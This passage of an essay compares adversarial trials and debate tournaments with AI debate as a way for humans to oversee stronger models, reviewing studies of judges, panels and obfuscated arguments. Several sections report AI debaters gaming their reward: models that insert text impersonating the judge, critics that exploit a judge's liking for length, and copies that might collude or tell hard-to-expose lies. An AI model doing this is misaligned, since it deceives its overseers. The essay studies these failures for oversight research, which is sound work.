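Teams there could also veto motions, and their vetoes suggest which side they expected to be harder. Fifteen opposing teams and two supporting teams vetoed the ransom motion, so debaters seem to have thought it harder to oppose. Similarly, 22 opposing teams and 4 supporting teams vetoed a motion about Iraqi rewards for killing militants, yet the opponents won 10 of the 14 debates on it. Either the debaters misjudged the motion, or the teams most worried about opposing it had used their vetoes to avoid it.

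Many motions have no purely factual answer. Tournaments have debated whether Western states should permanently revoke the citizenship of people who join terrorist organisations, and whether the weaker side in a war may deliberately harm enemy civilians. Under the manual, teams may argue about what makes a policy good, and judges should not apply their own standard. Two panels could therefore reach opposite verdicts without either making a factual mistake.

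### Skill and the choice of judges

A tournament can identify the best teams only if verdicts depend on something besides which side is right. If the right side always won and sides were assigned at random, every team would win about half of its debates in the long run, and the final ranking would depend on luck.

Experience seems to raise debaters' scores. In the Monash Debating Review (2013), Emma Pierson analysed 35,062 speaker scores from 14 major tournaments. Speakers scored about 1.8 points more per round for each additional year of experience. If both partners on a team had an extra year, their team's total would be about 3.6 points higher, and a one-point gap is enough to rank one team above another. Some of this difference may arise because weaker debaters quit sooner.

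Pierson's figures do not show what share of debate results is due to skill. To measure that, organisers would need to have the same teams debate the same motion repeatedly, switching sides and judges. If the share is large, the earlier calculation about unequal lawyers applies to debates too, and a big gap in skill can outweigh the advantage of being right.

It is also hard to tell how often judges agree. A British Parliamentary panel discusses the debate and tries to reach a consensus, voting only if time runs short, so the published ranking can hide early disagreement. The manual covers panels whose members all begin with the same ranking and panels in "chaos", where the members' rankings have nothing in common. NCFCA's *Team Policy Debate Judge Reminders and FAQs* (2025) warns that even experienced judges may disagree about close rounds. Neither document reports how often judges disagree.

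Studies of bias give indirect evidence that the choice of judges affects results. Pierson looked at 17 judges who had scored speakers at both the European and the world championships in 2013. Judges who favoured men or women at one championship tended to favour the same sex at the other. Falkenstien found that teams were more likely to survive the early knockout rounds when the panel included a judge from their home region. A thesis at Texas Tech University, *The "Dirty Slate"* (2005), found signs of political bias in the judging of parliamentary debate.

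### Debaters who persuade themselves

Debaters might still privately know which side has the better case. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) tested whether arguing for a side changes what debaters believe. It surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four British Parliamentary tournaments, two in person in 2019 and two online in 2020 and 2021. The tournaments covered 19 motions and assigned sides at random, so the two sides should have held the same beliefs on average before preparing.

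The debaters answered questions at the start of the tournament, after the 15 minutes of preparation, and after each debate. They estimated how likely it was that certain factual statements, each helpful to one side, were true. For a motion regretting freedom of movement in the European Union, one statement was that more than 35 per cent of British people in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. Debaters also estimated the chance that the side supporting the motion would win at least half of the other debates on it. Leaving out their own debate meant they were judging the strength of the case rather than their own ability. More accurate estimates gave them a better chance of a cash prize. Finally, they divided a donation between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion.

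The table compares debaters who had to support the motion with those who had to oppose it. A positive gap means each group leaned towards its own side.

| Measure | Gap after preparation | Gap after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in facts that help the supporting side | 7.2 percentage points | 5.1 percentage points |
| Confidence that the supporting side will win in other rooms | 5.9 percentage points | 7.9 percentage points |
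| Donation to a charity that fits the supporting side | 0.10 of a step on a nine-step scale (not significant) | 0.20 of a step |

The two groups had held the same factual beliefs at the start of the tournament, so fifteen minutes of preparing a case was enough to make their beliefs diverge before anyone had given a speech. The gaps in factual belief and confidence were about a quarter of a standard deviation. Averaged over all three measures, the effect was about a fifth as large as in earlier laboratory studies, which may have used more divisive subjects or been published because their results were striking.

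Hearing the other side for an hour did not reliably close the gaps. The rise in confidence is smaller than it looks, because the researchers measured confidence after the debate only at the online tournaments, where the gap was already 6.9 points before it. Debaters had listened to their opponents, since the average number of arguments they could think of for the other side rose from 2.8 to 3.5. But at the online tournaments, the gap in factual beliefs was still about 80 per cent as large on the second day as just after the debates.

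One-sided preparation explains part of the effect. Debaters came up with almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this difference accounted for 14 per cent of the shift in factual beliefs and 44 per cent of the shift in confidence. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 made no clear difference. The bias was known among debaters. Judges who were asked to predict it expected a gap of 10.5 points in factual beliefs at the online tournaments, where the actual gap was 7.8.

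An advocate's sincerity is therefore weak evidence that the advocate is right. A shift of a few percentage points is modest, but it came from random assignment to a side and fifteen minutes of work, whereas a lawyer may spend months on a case. As with Murrie's forensic experts, the bias can be sincere, so questions designed to catch a liar may miss it.

Debaters whose beliefs already suited their assigned side received slightly higher scores, though the evidence for this is borderline. Such an advantage would favour the truth only if debaters' beliefs were accurate to begin with, and on the facts in this study they were not. At the online tournaments, debaters had about a 65 per cent chance of winning the accuracy prize, and judges, who had no side to defend, had a 69 per cent chance. Both groups were too sure of themselves and would have had a 75 per cent chance if they had answered "50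 per cent" to every question.

Language models can be overconfident debaters too. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 debates between different models and privately asked each model to estimate its chance of winning. The average estimate rose from 73 per cent after the opening speeches to 83 per cent after the closing ones. Two opponents' chances should add up to 100 per cent, but in 62 per cent of the debates both models put their own chances at 75 per cent or more by the end. When models debated identical copies of themselves, their average estimate still rose from 64 to 75 per cent. Telling them that their chance was 50 per cent lowered the opening estimate to 50, but it then rose to 57. The models date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may behave differently. Irving and colleagues' proposal for AI debate treats unanswered arguments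 differently, but that difference alone would not correct overconfidence.

### Effects on speakers and audiences

Debating could improve people's reasoning even if the verdicts reveal little about the truth. In Schwardmann and colleagues' study, the gap in factual beliefs was about 10 points among less experienced debaters and 4 points among more experienced ones. Experience made no such difference to confidence. Practice may teach people to keep the facts separate from the case they are making, or people who already do this may stay in debating longer. We can't tell which from this study because the training was not randomly assigned.

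The debates also seem to have weakened political bias. Before them, debaters whose politics matched the supporting side gave facts favoring that side about 4.6 points more credence than other debaters did. Afterwards, the difference was 1.4 points, which could be due to chance. Many debaters had just argued against their own politics, which may be why this gap shrank while the gap between the assigned sides persisted. If so, making people argue for views they don't hold has some value regardless of who wins.

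Some public debates measure success by how the audience's opinions change. *Winning a Debate*, an analysis of the Intelligence Squared debate series, discusses the weaknesses of comparing votes before and after. Suppose 20 per cent of the audience support a motion at first, 60 per cent oppose it and 20 per cent are undecided. Afterwards, the figures are 30, 40 and 30. The supporters win with a gain of 10 percentage points, but the totals don't show whether they converted a tenth of the audience from outright opposition or won over only undecided people while some opponents became unsure.

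A large swing is also weak evidence of which side was right. If 90 per cent of an audience already accept a true statement, its defenders can gain at most 10 percentage points and their opponents up to 90. Scoring by the swing can therefore favour whichever side begins with less support, even if that side is unpopular because it is wrong.

### A fair hearing and a factual contest

Defenders of competitive debate can reply that it is meant to develop skill and give unpopular views a fair hearing, not to settle facts, and that a student who has to defend such a view should not lose because the judge disliked it from the start. Requiring judges to set aside their own views can sometimes help the truth too, because a speaker who challenges a mistaken belief can still win even if all the judges share it.

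Piotrowski's remedy for bad arguments keeps much of this protection. Judges would reject an argument if they could not explain it back to the debaters without adding reasoning of their own. This rule should exclude the bare claim about extinction, but not the false figure for water use, because a speaker could build it into a complete and coherent argument.

Checking the evidence would help catch false figures. The *General Debate Judge Guide* requires debaters to supply full citations on request, along with the sentences around any quotation. An opponent can then find out if a quotation is invented or misleading, but even a genuine quotation can come from a source that is wrong.

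Some evidence suggests that argument about factual questions can lead listeners to the right answer, but it comes from outside debate tournaments. Boudreau and McCubbins found this effect for easy maths problems. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reports that more persuasive AI debaters led judges to better answers.

A tournament could test this with people if its organisers chose factual motions with known answers and stopped requiring the two sides to be equally winnable. A simpler test would extend the surveys by Schwardmann and colleagues, who asked judges at the online tournaments about the facts before each debate. Asking the same questions afterwards would show whether hearing both sides had brought the judges, who had no stake in the result, closer to the truth.

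## Where courts and debate contests differ from AI debate

AI debate avoids some of the problems that make verdicts unreliable in courts and debate contests, but it has weaknesses that neither has. The table shows whether each difference should make AI debate more or less likely to reach the truth.

| Feature | Courts and debate contests | AI debate | Effect on AI debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the position | The client's interests or the organisers decide | Each debater chooses, in the original proposal | Favourable if the truth is usually easier to defend |
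| Equality of advocates | Depends on money and talent | The same model can argue both sides | Favourable |
| Access to evidence | Each side may know things the other does not | Both sides can see the same material | Favourable where the judge can trust the source |
| Penalties for lying | Perjury charges and damage to reputation in court, few in contests | Losing the debate | Unknown |
| Length | An hour to several months | Often a few hundred words | Unknown |
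| Repetition | Most cases have one trial, and most motions a few dozen debates | The same judge can decide a huge number of debates | Helps researchers find errors, but also helps debaters exploit them |
| Independence of advocates | Different people with different training | Copies that share blind spots | Unfavourable |
| Use of the verdict | Settles one case or ranks teams | Trains the debaters | Unfavourable if the judge's errors follow a pattern |

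### Choosing what to defend

In the proposal by Irving and colleagues, each debater picks its own answer, unlike advocates in a trial or tournament. Both may pick the same answer, so neither has to defend a false one.

When debaters can choose which answer to defend, a small advantage for the truth could be enough to lead the judge to it. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the true one wins 60 per cent of debates between equally skilled debaters. If an experimenter assigns the sides, the judge is wrong in 40 per cent of debates. But debaters who choose their own sides do best by always defending the true answer, so training should push both towards it. The same freedom makes a judge's weaknesses more harmful. If the false answer would win 60 per cent of the time, both debaters do best by defending it, and the judge never hears the case for the true one.

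Most experiments assign the sides anyway. Irving and colleagues did so in theirs, reasoning that if an honest debater can beat any liar, honesty must be the best strategy. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) also had one debater defend the right answer and the other a wrong one. The debaters in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) were told not to concede.

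Researchers need to know how accuracy varies from question to question, because the average accuracy in such experiments does not show how often debaters would choose the truth. Suppose judges are right 75 per cent of the time on average. If they are right 75 per cent of the time on every question, the truth is always the better choice. But they could reach the same average by always being right on slightly more than half of the questions and being right slightly less than half of the time on the rest, where a lie would be the better choice.

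*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the original proposal. One debater gave its own answer to a maths problem, and the other, the critic, responded. However, the critic received a higher reward when the judge rejected the answer, even if the answer was right. Some critics were told to confirm correct solutions, but late in training they rarely did.

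### One exposed flaw

Irving and colleagues also want a debater to win by exposing a flaw in any one of the opponent's arguments. This rule lets a judge decide about a long argument after looking at a small part of it. In many debate contests, however, judges penalize speakers who leave some arguments unanswered.

For example, a debater might state how many prime numbers there are below a million. The debater must also state how many lie in each half of that range. If the total is wrong and the two counts add up to it, at least one of them must be wrong, and the opponent picks a half with a wrong count. The debater then divides that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds, the dispute is about a single number. The judge only has to check some additions and whether that number is prime.

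The rule works less well when a conclusion rests on many weak pieces of evidence. If six witnesses each give a slight reason to think a driver was speeding, showing that one was mistaken should not settle the matter. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. They also worry that a judge may keep believing an emotionally convincing argument after the opponent has shown a different one was misleading. People who combine evidence into a single story, as Pennington and Hastie's jurors did, might find the rule especially hard to follow.

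### Two copies of one advocate

Courts cannot make opposing lawyers equally good, but AI developers can use the same model for both sides. Michael and colleagues point out that this addresses a common criticism of trials, that the more skilled or better-funded side has an unfair advantage. Even with equally able debaters, one role may be easier than the other. To offset any advantage from speaking order, Irving and colleagues suggest having both debaters speak at once or holding each debate twice with the order reversed.

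Copies can also have the same evidence. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, both debaters read a whole short story, while the judge saw only the passages they quoted. The software highlighted genuine quotations, so neither debater could fake one, and either could supply a passage the other had left out. This is close to the situation in which Milgrom and Roberts's naive court gets every award right. It also avoids the problem in Block and Parker's experiments, where adversarial questioning did badly when only one party knew the decisive fact.

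These advantages require a source the judge can trust. Irving and colleagues note that debating how a coin landed is useless if nobody can reveal the coin. Michael and colleagues add that some knowledge, such as an expert's intuition, may come from so many examples that no short quotation can convey it.

Copies of the same model, however, are likely to make the same mistakes. A defence lawyer may notice a prosecutor's error because the two have talked to different people. If a model misunderstands a point of chemistry, both copies may accept the same false premise, and the judge may take their agreement as confirmation. When Barnes, Christiano and colleagues tested debate with human debaters at OpenAI in 2019, they told judges to assume that any claim both sides accepted was true (*Writeup*).

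Copies could also cooperate against the judge, though making one side's gain the other's loss discourages this. Irving and colleagues warn that rewarding both debaters for seeming honest would weaken that protection, because they could tell lies that agree with each other. They also suggest letting each debater see the other's internal computations, which no court could do. The opponent could then easily discover deliberate lies, but might still struggle to prove them to the judge.

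### Verdicts that train the advocates

A court's verdict settles a dispute, whereas a verdict in AI debate is a reward that changes how the debaters behave. After training, the developer can use the model's answers without holding more debates.

This changes which errors matter most. Suppose a judge is wrong in 20 per cent of debates, by chance. Each of these errors would be an injustice in court, but in training true answers would still earn more reward on average, so the errors would mainly slow learning. Suppose another judge is wrong in only 5 per cent of debates, but always because a debater used the same trick. A court with that judge would make few mistakes, but training would reward the trick, so debaters would use it more often and the error rate would rise.

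Repetition makes such tricks easier to find. In Galanter's account, repeat players learn over many cases what judges want. AI debaters can learn this way much faster, and their judge may never change. Kenton and colleagues trained a model with a fixed, weaker judge. Without a critic, the model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the missing critic, and eventually did so in nearly every answer. Training with a critic prevented this.

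In early trials, the critic learned that the judge favoured long criticisms, and it soon won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting criticisms to 150 words, but they acknowledge that this may be too short to explain a subtle error. The right length for a debate is therefore uncertain. AI systems could argue for weeks at little cost, but the judge's time is limited. Barnes and colleagues aimed for judges to be right more than 90 per cent of the time after spending at most ten minutes on a debate.

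Unlike courts, researchers can also rerun the same AI debate with a new judge or with the sides swapped to learn what the judge tends to get wrong.

It is unclear whether AI debate punishes lying more effectively than courts do. Irving and colleagues want judges to penalise any misleading statement that the opponent exposes, even if that leaves the original question unanswered. Michael and colleagues did not require this, because an honest debater can misread a story. Their judges still usually turned against a debater caught in an obvious lie. Either way, judges can penalise a lie only if someone exposes it, so training may teach debaters to tell lies that are hard to expose.

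### Whether a neutral AI could investigate instead

Critics of adversarial trials often recommend a neutral magistrate. Michael and colleagues reply that this option isn't available for AI, because somebody would first have to train the magistrate to seek the truth, which is the problem debate is meant to solve.

The reply is convincing if the magistrate is a single AI system more capable than the people supervising it. A human magistrate's pay doesn't normally depend on the verdict, and other judges of similar ability can review the work. An AI magistrate trained on a weaker judge's approval would learn to write reports that the judge finds convincing, whether or not they are true.

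But debate also depends on a judge who tries to find the truth. Its advantage is that it requires high capability only of the debaters and trustworthiness only of the judge, while a magistrate needs both. The argument therefore does not rule out a mixed procedure like the one Langbein admired, in which a trusted but weaker judge questions capable partisans. Michael and colleagues' own judges could question the debaters between rounds.

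Developers could also train a magistrate on questions with known answers and hope that it stays honest on the rest. Experiments would have to test whether it does, since the objection that this plan is circular doesn't settle the question.

### Competing to persuade a biased judge

Competition may simply make debaters better at exploiting a judge's biases. *Briefly thinking through some analogs of debate*, Tyre's summary of a conversation with the AI researcher John Wentworth, compares AI debate to an efficient market. Suppose people expect lollipops to give them three times as much pleasure as they really do. Competition keeps the price close to the cost of production, but people still buy too many lollipops, because sellers respond to what buyers choose rather than what they would enjoy. Similarly, training rewards debaters for exploiting any gap between what persuades the judge and what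 is true.

A lollipop maker gains little by telling customers that lollipops are disappointing, because they may stop buying lollipops altogether, but a debater can win by showing the judge that the other side is exploiting a bias. Debaters can therefore correct a bias that the judge recognises once someone points it out, but they are likely to exploit one that persists after an explanation. Irving and colleagues make a similar point about people's tendency to accept arguments for what they already believe. They say skilled debaters would help if this bias is easier to reduce than to increase, and would do harm otherwise.

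Tyre also argues that the truth can take longer to defend than to attack. Refuting a simple false claim may take a textbook's worth of explanation, which gives a dishonest opponent more to criticise. Suppose a judge would wrongly reject 2 per cent of the steps in a sound argument. A ten-step argument would have about an 18 per cent chance of containing at least one such step, while a thousand-step argument would almost certainly contain one. A skilled opponent will look for that step.

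A reader of Tyre's article replied that long arguments also contain more genuine mistakes, so judges are right to be suspicious of them. Such suspicion is reasonable in general, but it does not help when the true explanation is long. The single-flaw rule helps more, because the honest debater needs to defend only the steps that the opponent attacks, though the opponent can still choose the step that the judge understands worst.

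### Flaws that nobody can locate

The single-flaw rule also assumes that an honest debater can find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that when they had people debate difficult physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither could find the flaw.

They use RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes, to explain the problem. The honest debater says the number has smaller factors and cites a mathematical test that can show this without finding them. The liar says it has none, picks some number X, and claims there is no factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater cannot say which without knowing something about the factors, which are extremely hard to find. The liar then copies the honest debater's objection and says there must be a mistake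 somewhere in the proof that the test works.

A judge might see through this example, because the proof is much simpler than the search for factors. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. Barnes and Christiano describe how a liar can construct such an argument. The liar chooses a supporting claim that would probably be true if the liar's answer were right, but has about a 50 per cent chance of being true if that answer is wrong. The liar then defends that claim with another of the same kind, and so on. If the answer is wrong and the claims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is less than one in a thousand, but neither debater knows which are false.

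If an argument has a thousand steps and one is false, a judge who checks ten at random has a 1 per cent chance of finding it. The judge might find it by checking every step, but then the debate would save no effort. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* adds that the version of an argument that people can check may be too long to write out, even if the AI's own version is short.

The burden of proof matters when nobody can refute an argument. A judge who accepts all such arguments will let false ones win, but a judge who rejects them will also reject long arguments that are correct. Michael and colleagues did not find this to be a significant problem in their experiment, but their debaters could often settle a point by quoting the story they were debating.

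Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, place the burden on the debater who makes the argument, the prover. The prover divides the argument into smaller claims, and the other debater, the estimator, gives each one a probability. The prover must then pick one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. In the RSA example, the estimator could give each of the liar's claims a probability of 50 per cent. The liar also does not know the factors, so it cannot reliably show that either probability is too high or too low, and it loses.

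This protects against false arguments at the cost of rejecting some true ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win only with a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. (Three of the researchers found and corrected an error in an early version of the main theorem.)

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why stability matters. A claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. Suppose the claim is false, but a debater says 66 papers support it. At least 17 of the 66 must be wrong or not support it, so an opponent who checks one at random has about a one-in-four chance of finding an error. If the debater says only 50 papers support the claim, a single bad paper could overturn it, and the opponent may have to check all 50.

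In Li and colleagues' version, a debater can object that the opponent's argument is too fragile, and the opponent loses if the objection is right. Under this rule, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. This guarantee holds for every question, whereas Brown-Cohen and colleagues' guarantee against false arguments holds only on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no other set of rules can do substantially better on these problems if human judgement is available only as answers to individual questions.

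Both sets of proofs assume that the human judge answers the simplest questions correctly, so they do not cover a judge whose biases affect those answers. Training may also cause problems. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou were the first to train language models on the prover-estimator game from start to finish. They report misaligned incentives even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

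### What AI debate could borrow from courts

Courts have long dealt with arguments that mislead people. Under Rule 403 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge may exclude relevant evidence if the danger of confusing or misleading the jury substantially outweighs the evidence's value. Developers could similarly train debaters to avoid certain kinds of argument, or have a mediator remove them before the judge sees the debate.

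One objection is that some legal rules serve aims other than accuracy, such as keeping a client's conversations with a lawyer private. Another is that lawmakers may have been wrong about what misleads jurors. Defenders of the idea can reply that most rules of evidence do aim at accuracy, and that American courts interpret the exceptions for private conversations narrowly. Developers could leave those exceptions out of AI debate.

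Even rules that help jurors may not suit an AI judge, which might ignore a defendant's earlier conviction but give too much weight to text in capital letters. A better approach would be to test what misleads each judge by holding debates on questions with known answers, with and without a given kind of argument. Excluding arguments could also work better than it does in court, because jurors often can't disregard what they have heard, while an AI judge can start again with a transcript from which the mediator has deleted the argument.

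Cross-examination is another possible model. Barnes and colleagues found that dishonest debaters exploited ambiguous words. In one debate about an iceberg containing an air bubble, a debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its "displacement" increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the total displacement does not, so the water need not spill over. If it means the ice and the air together, its displacement doesn't increase. The debater switched between these meanings depending on which part of the argument was being challenged.

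They let the opponent question a copy of the debater saved just after it made the statement. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument the opponent will attack later, so it cannot choose the more convenient meaning. If its answers are consistent, the opponent knows which step to challenge; otherwise, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction. A lawyer can confront a witness with an earlier statement, but cannot go back to when the witness made it and ask what it meant.

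The method could still be unfair to honest debaters, because the rules let the opponent ask a question about ten times and show the judge only the answer most useful to the opponent. An honest debater who gives a confused answer 5 per cent of the time has a 40 per cent chance of giving at least one in ten attempts. Letting the debater show the judge the other nine answers would serve the same purpose as re-examination in court.

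Developers might also borrow from courts that ask opposing experts to list what they agree and disagree about before a hearing. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) similarly proposes that AI systems work together to reduce a complex disagreement to simpler points that a weaker judge can check. This could save the judge's time, but if the systems are copies, the list may leave out any mistake they share.

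## Whether AI debate experiments repeat the human patterns

If AI debate works like a trial, whatever helps or misleads human fact-finders should have the same effect on judges in AI debate experiments. Four ideas from the human evidence are specific enough to test: judges do better with evidence they can check, two opposed advisers are better than one, several judges are better than one, and advocates argue better for what they believe. Many of the experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer.

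### Evidence that judges can check

Two older experiments gave judges verified quotations from a short story that only the debaters could read. In theory, this kind of evidence favours adversarial procedure. Michael and colleagues used human judges with human debaters in one version and GPT-4 debaters in another. Khan, Hughes and colleagues used AI debaters with both human and AI judges in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The table shows the percentage of questions that judges answered correctly.

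| Experiment | No adviser | One adviser | Two opposed debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | – | 74 | 84 |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | – | 80 | 78 |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | 60 | 78 | 88 |
| Khan and colleagues, AI judges | 48 | 54 | 76 |

Verified quotations alone do not explain the gains, because single advisers could use them too. In the all-human version, single advisers showed judges 5.8 per cent of the story on average, compared with 3.5 per cent in debates, yet judges with a single adviser were right less often. In about half of their mistakes, they had failed to get the key passage from a dishonest adviser. An opponent would have had a strong reason to quote it, just as the driver in the example based on Milgrom and Roberts has a reason to produce the bills. GPT-4 was a poor opponent in 2023. It quoted less than half as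 much as people did, and about a third of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations.

Debate helped less when judges could see everything the debaters saw. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested AI judges on nine tasks. On tasks where only the debaters could read a source text, judges were clearly more accurate with debate than alone, but not more accurate than judges who could read the text themselves. On the other tasks, which included maths, logic and questions about images, debate had little or no advantage over judging alone.

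A more recent experiment found that debate can help a weaker judge even when nothing is hidden from it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The judge's score gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Compared with hearing only the proposer, debate improved that score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two.

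In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections. For example, a critic might name an input on which a program fails, and the judge could work through it. In one of the unsuccessful pairings, the judge did its own checking in 67 to 82 per cent of the correct verdicts reviewed when it had no critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent when it had one. Instead, it summarised the critic's opinion, much as a juror might accept an expert's conclusion without following the reasoning.

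The human evidence therefore predicted these results fairly well, including the need for a judge who can follow the argument. Boudreau and McCubbins also found that reasons helped listeners more than bare statements did, but only on easy problems. However, tasks with a hidden text differ from those without one in two ways: the judge has much more to learn, having not read the story, and the debaters can use verified quotations. An informed adviser might therefore help even without the quotations. Khan and colleagues expected verification to matter, because a dishonest debater could otherwise invent a different story. To isolate its effect, an experiment would have to keep the text hidden and change only whether judges can trust the quotations.

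### Two opposed advisers against one

Earlier experiments with people had mixed results. A second adviser helped in Wu and Ye's experiment, where nobody could falsify the evidence, but not in the Trento experiment, where advisers could misreport a number. The AI experiments with verified quotations are more like Wu and Ye's, so it is unsurprising that debate had an advantage in most of them.

However, debate can easily outperform the usual form of consultancy, because the experimenter makes the adviser defend the wrong answer half of the time. Suppose a model answers 90 per cent of questions correctly. A judge who always believes it will be right 90 per cent of the time if it argues for its own answer, but only 50 per cent of the time if its side is assigned at random. A debate that produces 75 per cent accuracy would therefore be better than consultancy with assigned sides but worse than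 consultancy in which the model argues for its own answer.

In their 2024 experiments, Kenton and colleagues also let the AI choose which answer to defend. A single adviser then convinced the judge equally often whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. With an opponent, the judge was much better at rejecting wrong choices and slightly worse at accepting right ones. Elasky and colleagues also let their single adviser defend its own answer, so the gains they found do not come from forcing the adviser to lie. On the programming problems, the judge did worse with a second independent adviser than with a critic, which suggests that criticism helped more than additional advocacy.

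Most of the critic's benefit came from its first message. In the successful pairings, removing all later replies left 94 to 99 per cent of verdicts unchanged. Replies may matter more in training. In Kenton and colleagues' 2026 training experiment, letting the model reply to its critic helped more when the judge was weaker. The weaker judge's results with the model's reply nearly matched the stronger judge's results without it. However, both judges' verdicts became less reliable as training continued.

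In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, published in October 2026, María Victoria Carro and colleagues compared giving human judges one adviser with giving them two. Their five experiments had 507 participants and covered ten scientific and technological subjects. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read an exchange and chose again. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which could not offer verified quotations. One question paired the true statement that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market, with the false statement that the country had funded early research and then decided such flights were not viable.

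Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent among the 92 people who judged a debate alone, while it went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent among the 80 who heard a single adviser. Since the debate group started lower, it had more room to improve, but the changes of mind point the same way:

| | Began wrong, switched to right | Began right, switched to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| After a debate | 19 of 54 | 4 of 38 |
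| After a single adviser | 16 of 39 | 18 of 41 |

People who heard one adviser changed their views in both directions about equally, as they would if they tended to believe the adviser, whichever side the experimenters had assigned it. Their average confidence also rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

The 16-point gain from debate may be too high an estimate. Accuracy rose less in two other groups that read debates before discussing them, from 52 to 63 per cent in one and from 50 to 54 per cent in the other. Across all three groups, the accuracy of 324 people rose from 48 to 59 per cent. That is far below the 88 per cent that Khan and colleagues' human judges reached with verified quotations, although the tasks differed in many other ways.

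The AI judges showed no comparable gain in most settings. After a debate, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 per cent, but the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72 to 48 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 per cent, though that drop could be due to chance. These judges are well behind the best models of late 2026. Most also knew many of the answers beforehand, which left them less to learn from a debate and more chances to be misled.

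To make the comparison fairer, Carro and colleagues instructed the AI judges to hold a true or false belief about each subject, which brought their starting accuracy close to 50 per cent. Two of the five larger models then improved significantly, by 7 and 10 points, while Claude Sonnet 4 did not improve. But the judges were told both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change their minds if they heard strong reasons, so a model that kept a false belief may just have been following the first instruction. We therefore cannot infer from human results whether a particular AI judge will benefit from debate.

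### Panels of judges

Carro and colleagues tested whether panels do better than individuals, as Condorcet's theorem suggests they can. They sorted the answers of 216 participants into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate but never met. The groups' majority answer was right 43.1 per cent of the time before the debate and 62.5 per cent afterwards. With votes weighted by each person's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent afterwards, the best result in the study.

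Most of that 20-point rise came from the debate, because the votes were pooled both before and after it. If three people are each right 59 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, their majority is right 63 per cent of the time, which is almost identical to the observed result. Voting therefore added about four points. Weighting the votes by confidence gave the right answer in 47 groups instead of 45, too small a difference to show that weighting helps.

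Discussing the debate in groups of two to four for three to ten minutes did not help people either. Their accuracy went from 63.0 to 62.2 per cent. This fits the finding that juries usually reach the verdict most jurors favoured at the start.

The AI panels contained judges assigned either true or false beliefs. Uniform panels were made up of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, while mixed panels used five different models. The table shows how often judges in the minority changed their answer during discussion, when the panel did not have to agree.

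| Panel | Correct minority judges who gave up the right answer | Mistaken minority judges who adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| Three, uniform | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven, uniform | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three, mixed | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven, mixed | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In uniform panels, correct minorities yielded to the majority more often than mistaken ones, even though the correct judges reported more confidence. Chance may explain some of this, but the contrast between uniform and mixed panels of seven is clear. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58 to 64 per cent, whereas requiring uniform panels of three to agree lowered their accuracy from 49 to 44 per cent. Panels of seven were not reliably better than panels of three.

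This is roughly what the human evidence would suggest for judges who share each other's errors. But the mixed panels also differed in other ways. The researchers gave the panel members different demographic profiles, and some of the models may have been better judges. They also did not test mixed panels that voted without discussion, the arrangement that the human results favour.

Panels might also help in training, where debaters can learn to exploit a judge's errors. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 argument by Voudouris, Witte and Akata, made on theoretical grounds, that diverse panels could reduce this danger. Suppose a debater finds that one judge always believes an argument containing an invented statistic. If the other two judges on a panel do not share this weakness, they outvote the first and the debater gains nothing from the trick, whereas three copies of the first judge would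 all accept the argument.

The human voting results don't show that this defence works. Carro and colleagues' debaters argued for fixed statements and had no chance to learn what fooled their judges, so the experiment measured performance against ordinary arguments. Voudouris and colleagues are concerned with the most misleading argument a debater could find. A debater trained against a mixed panel would look for arguments that mislead any two of its three members, and a useful test would have to allow that search.

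### Arguing for what one believes

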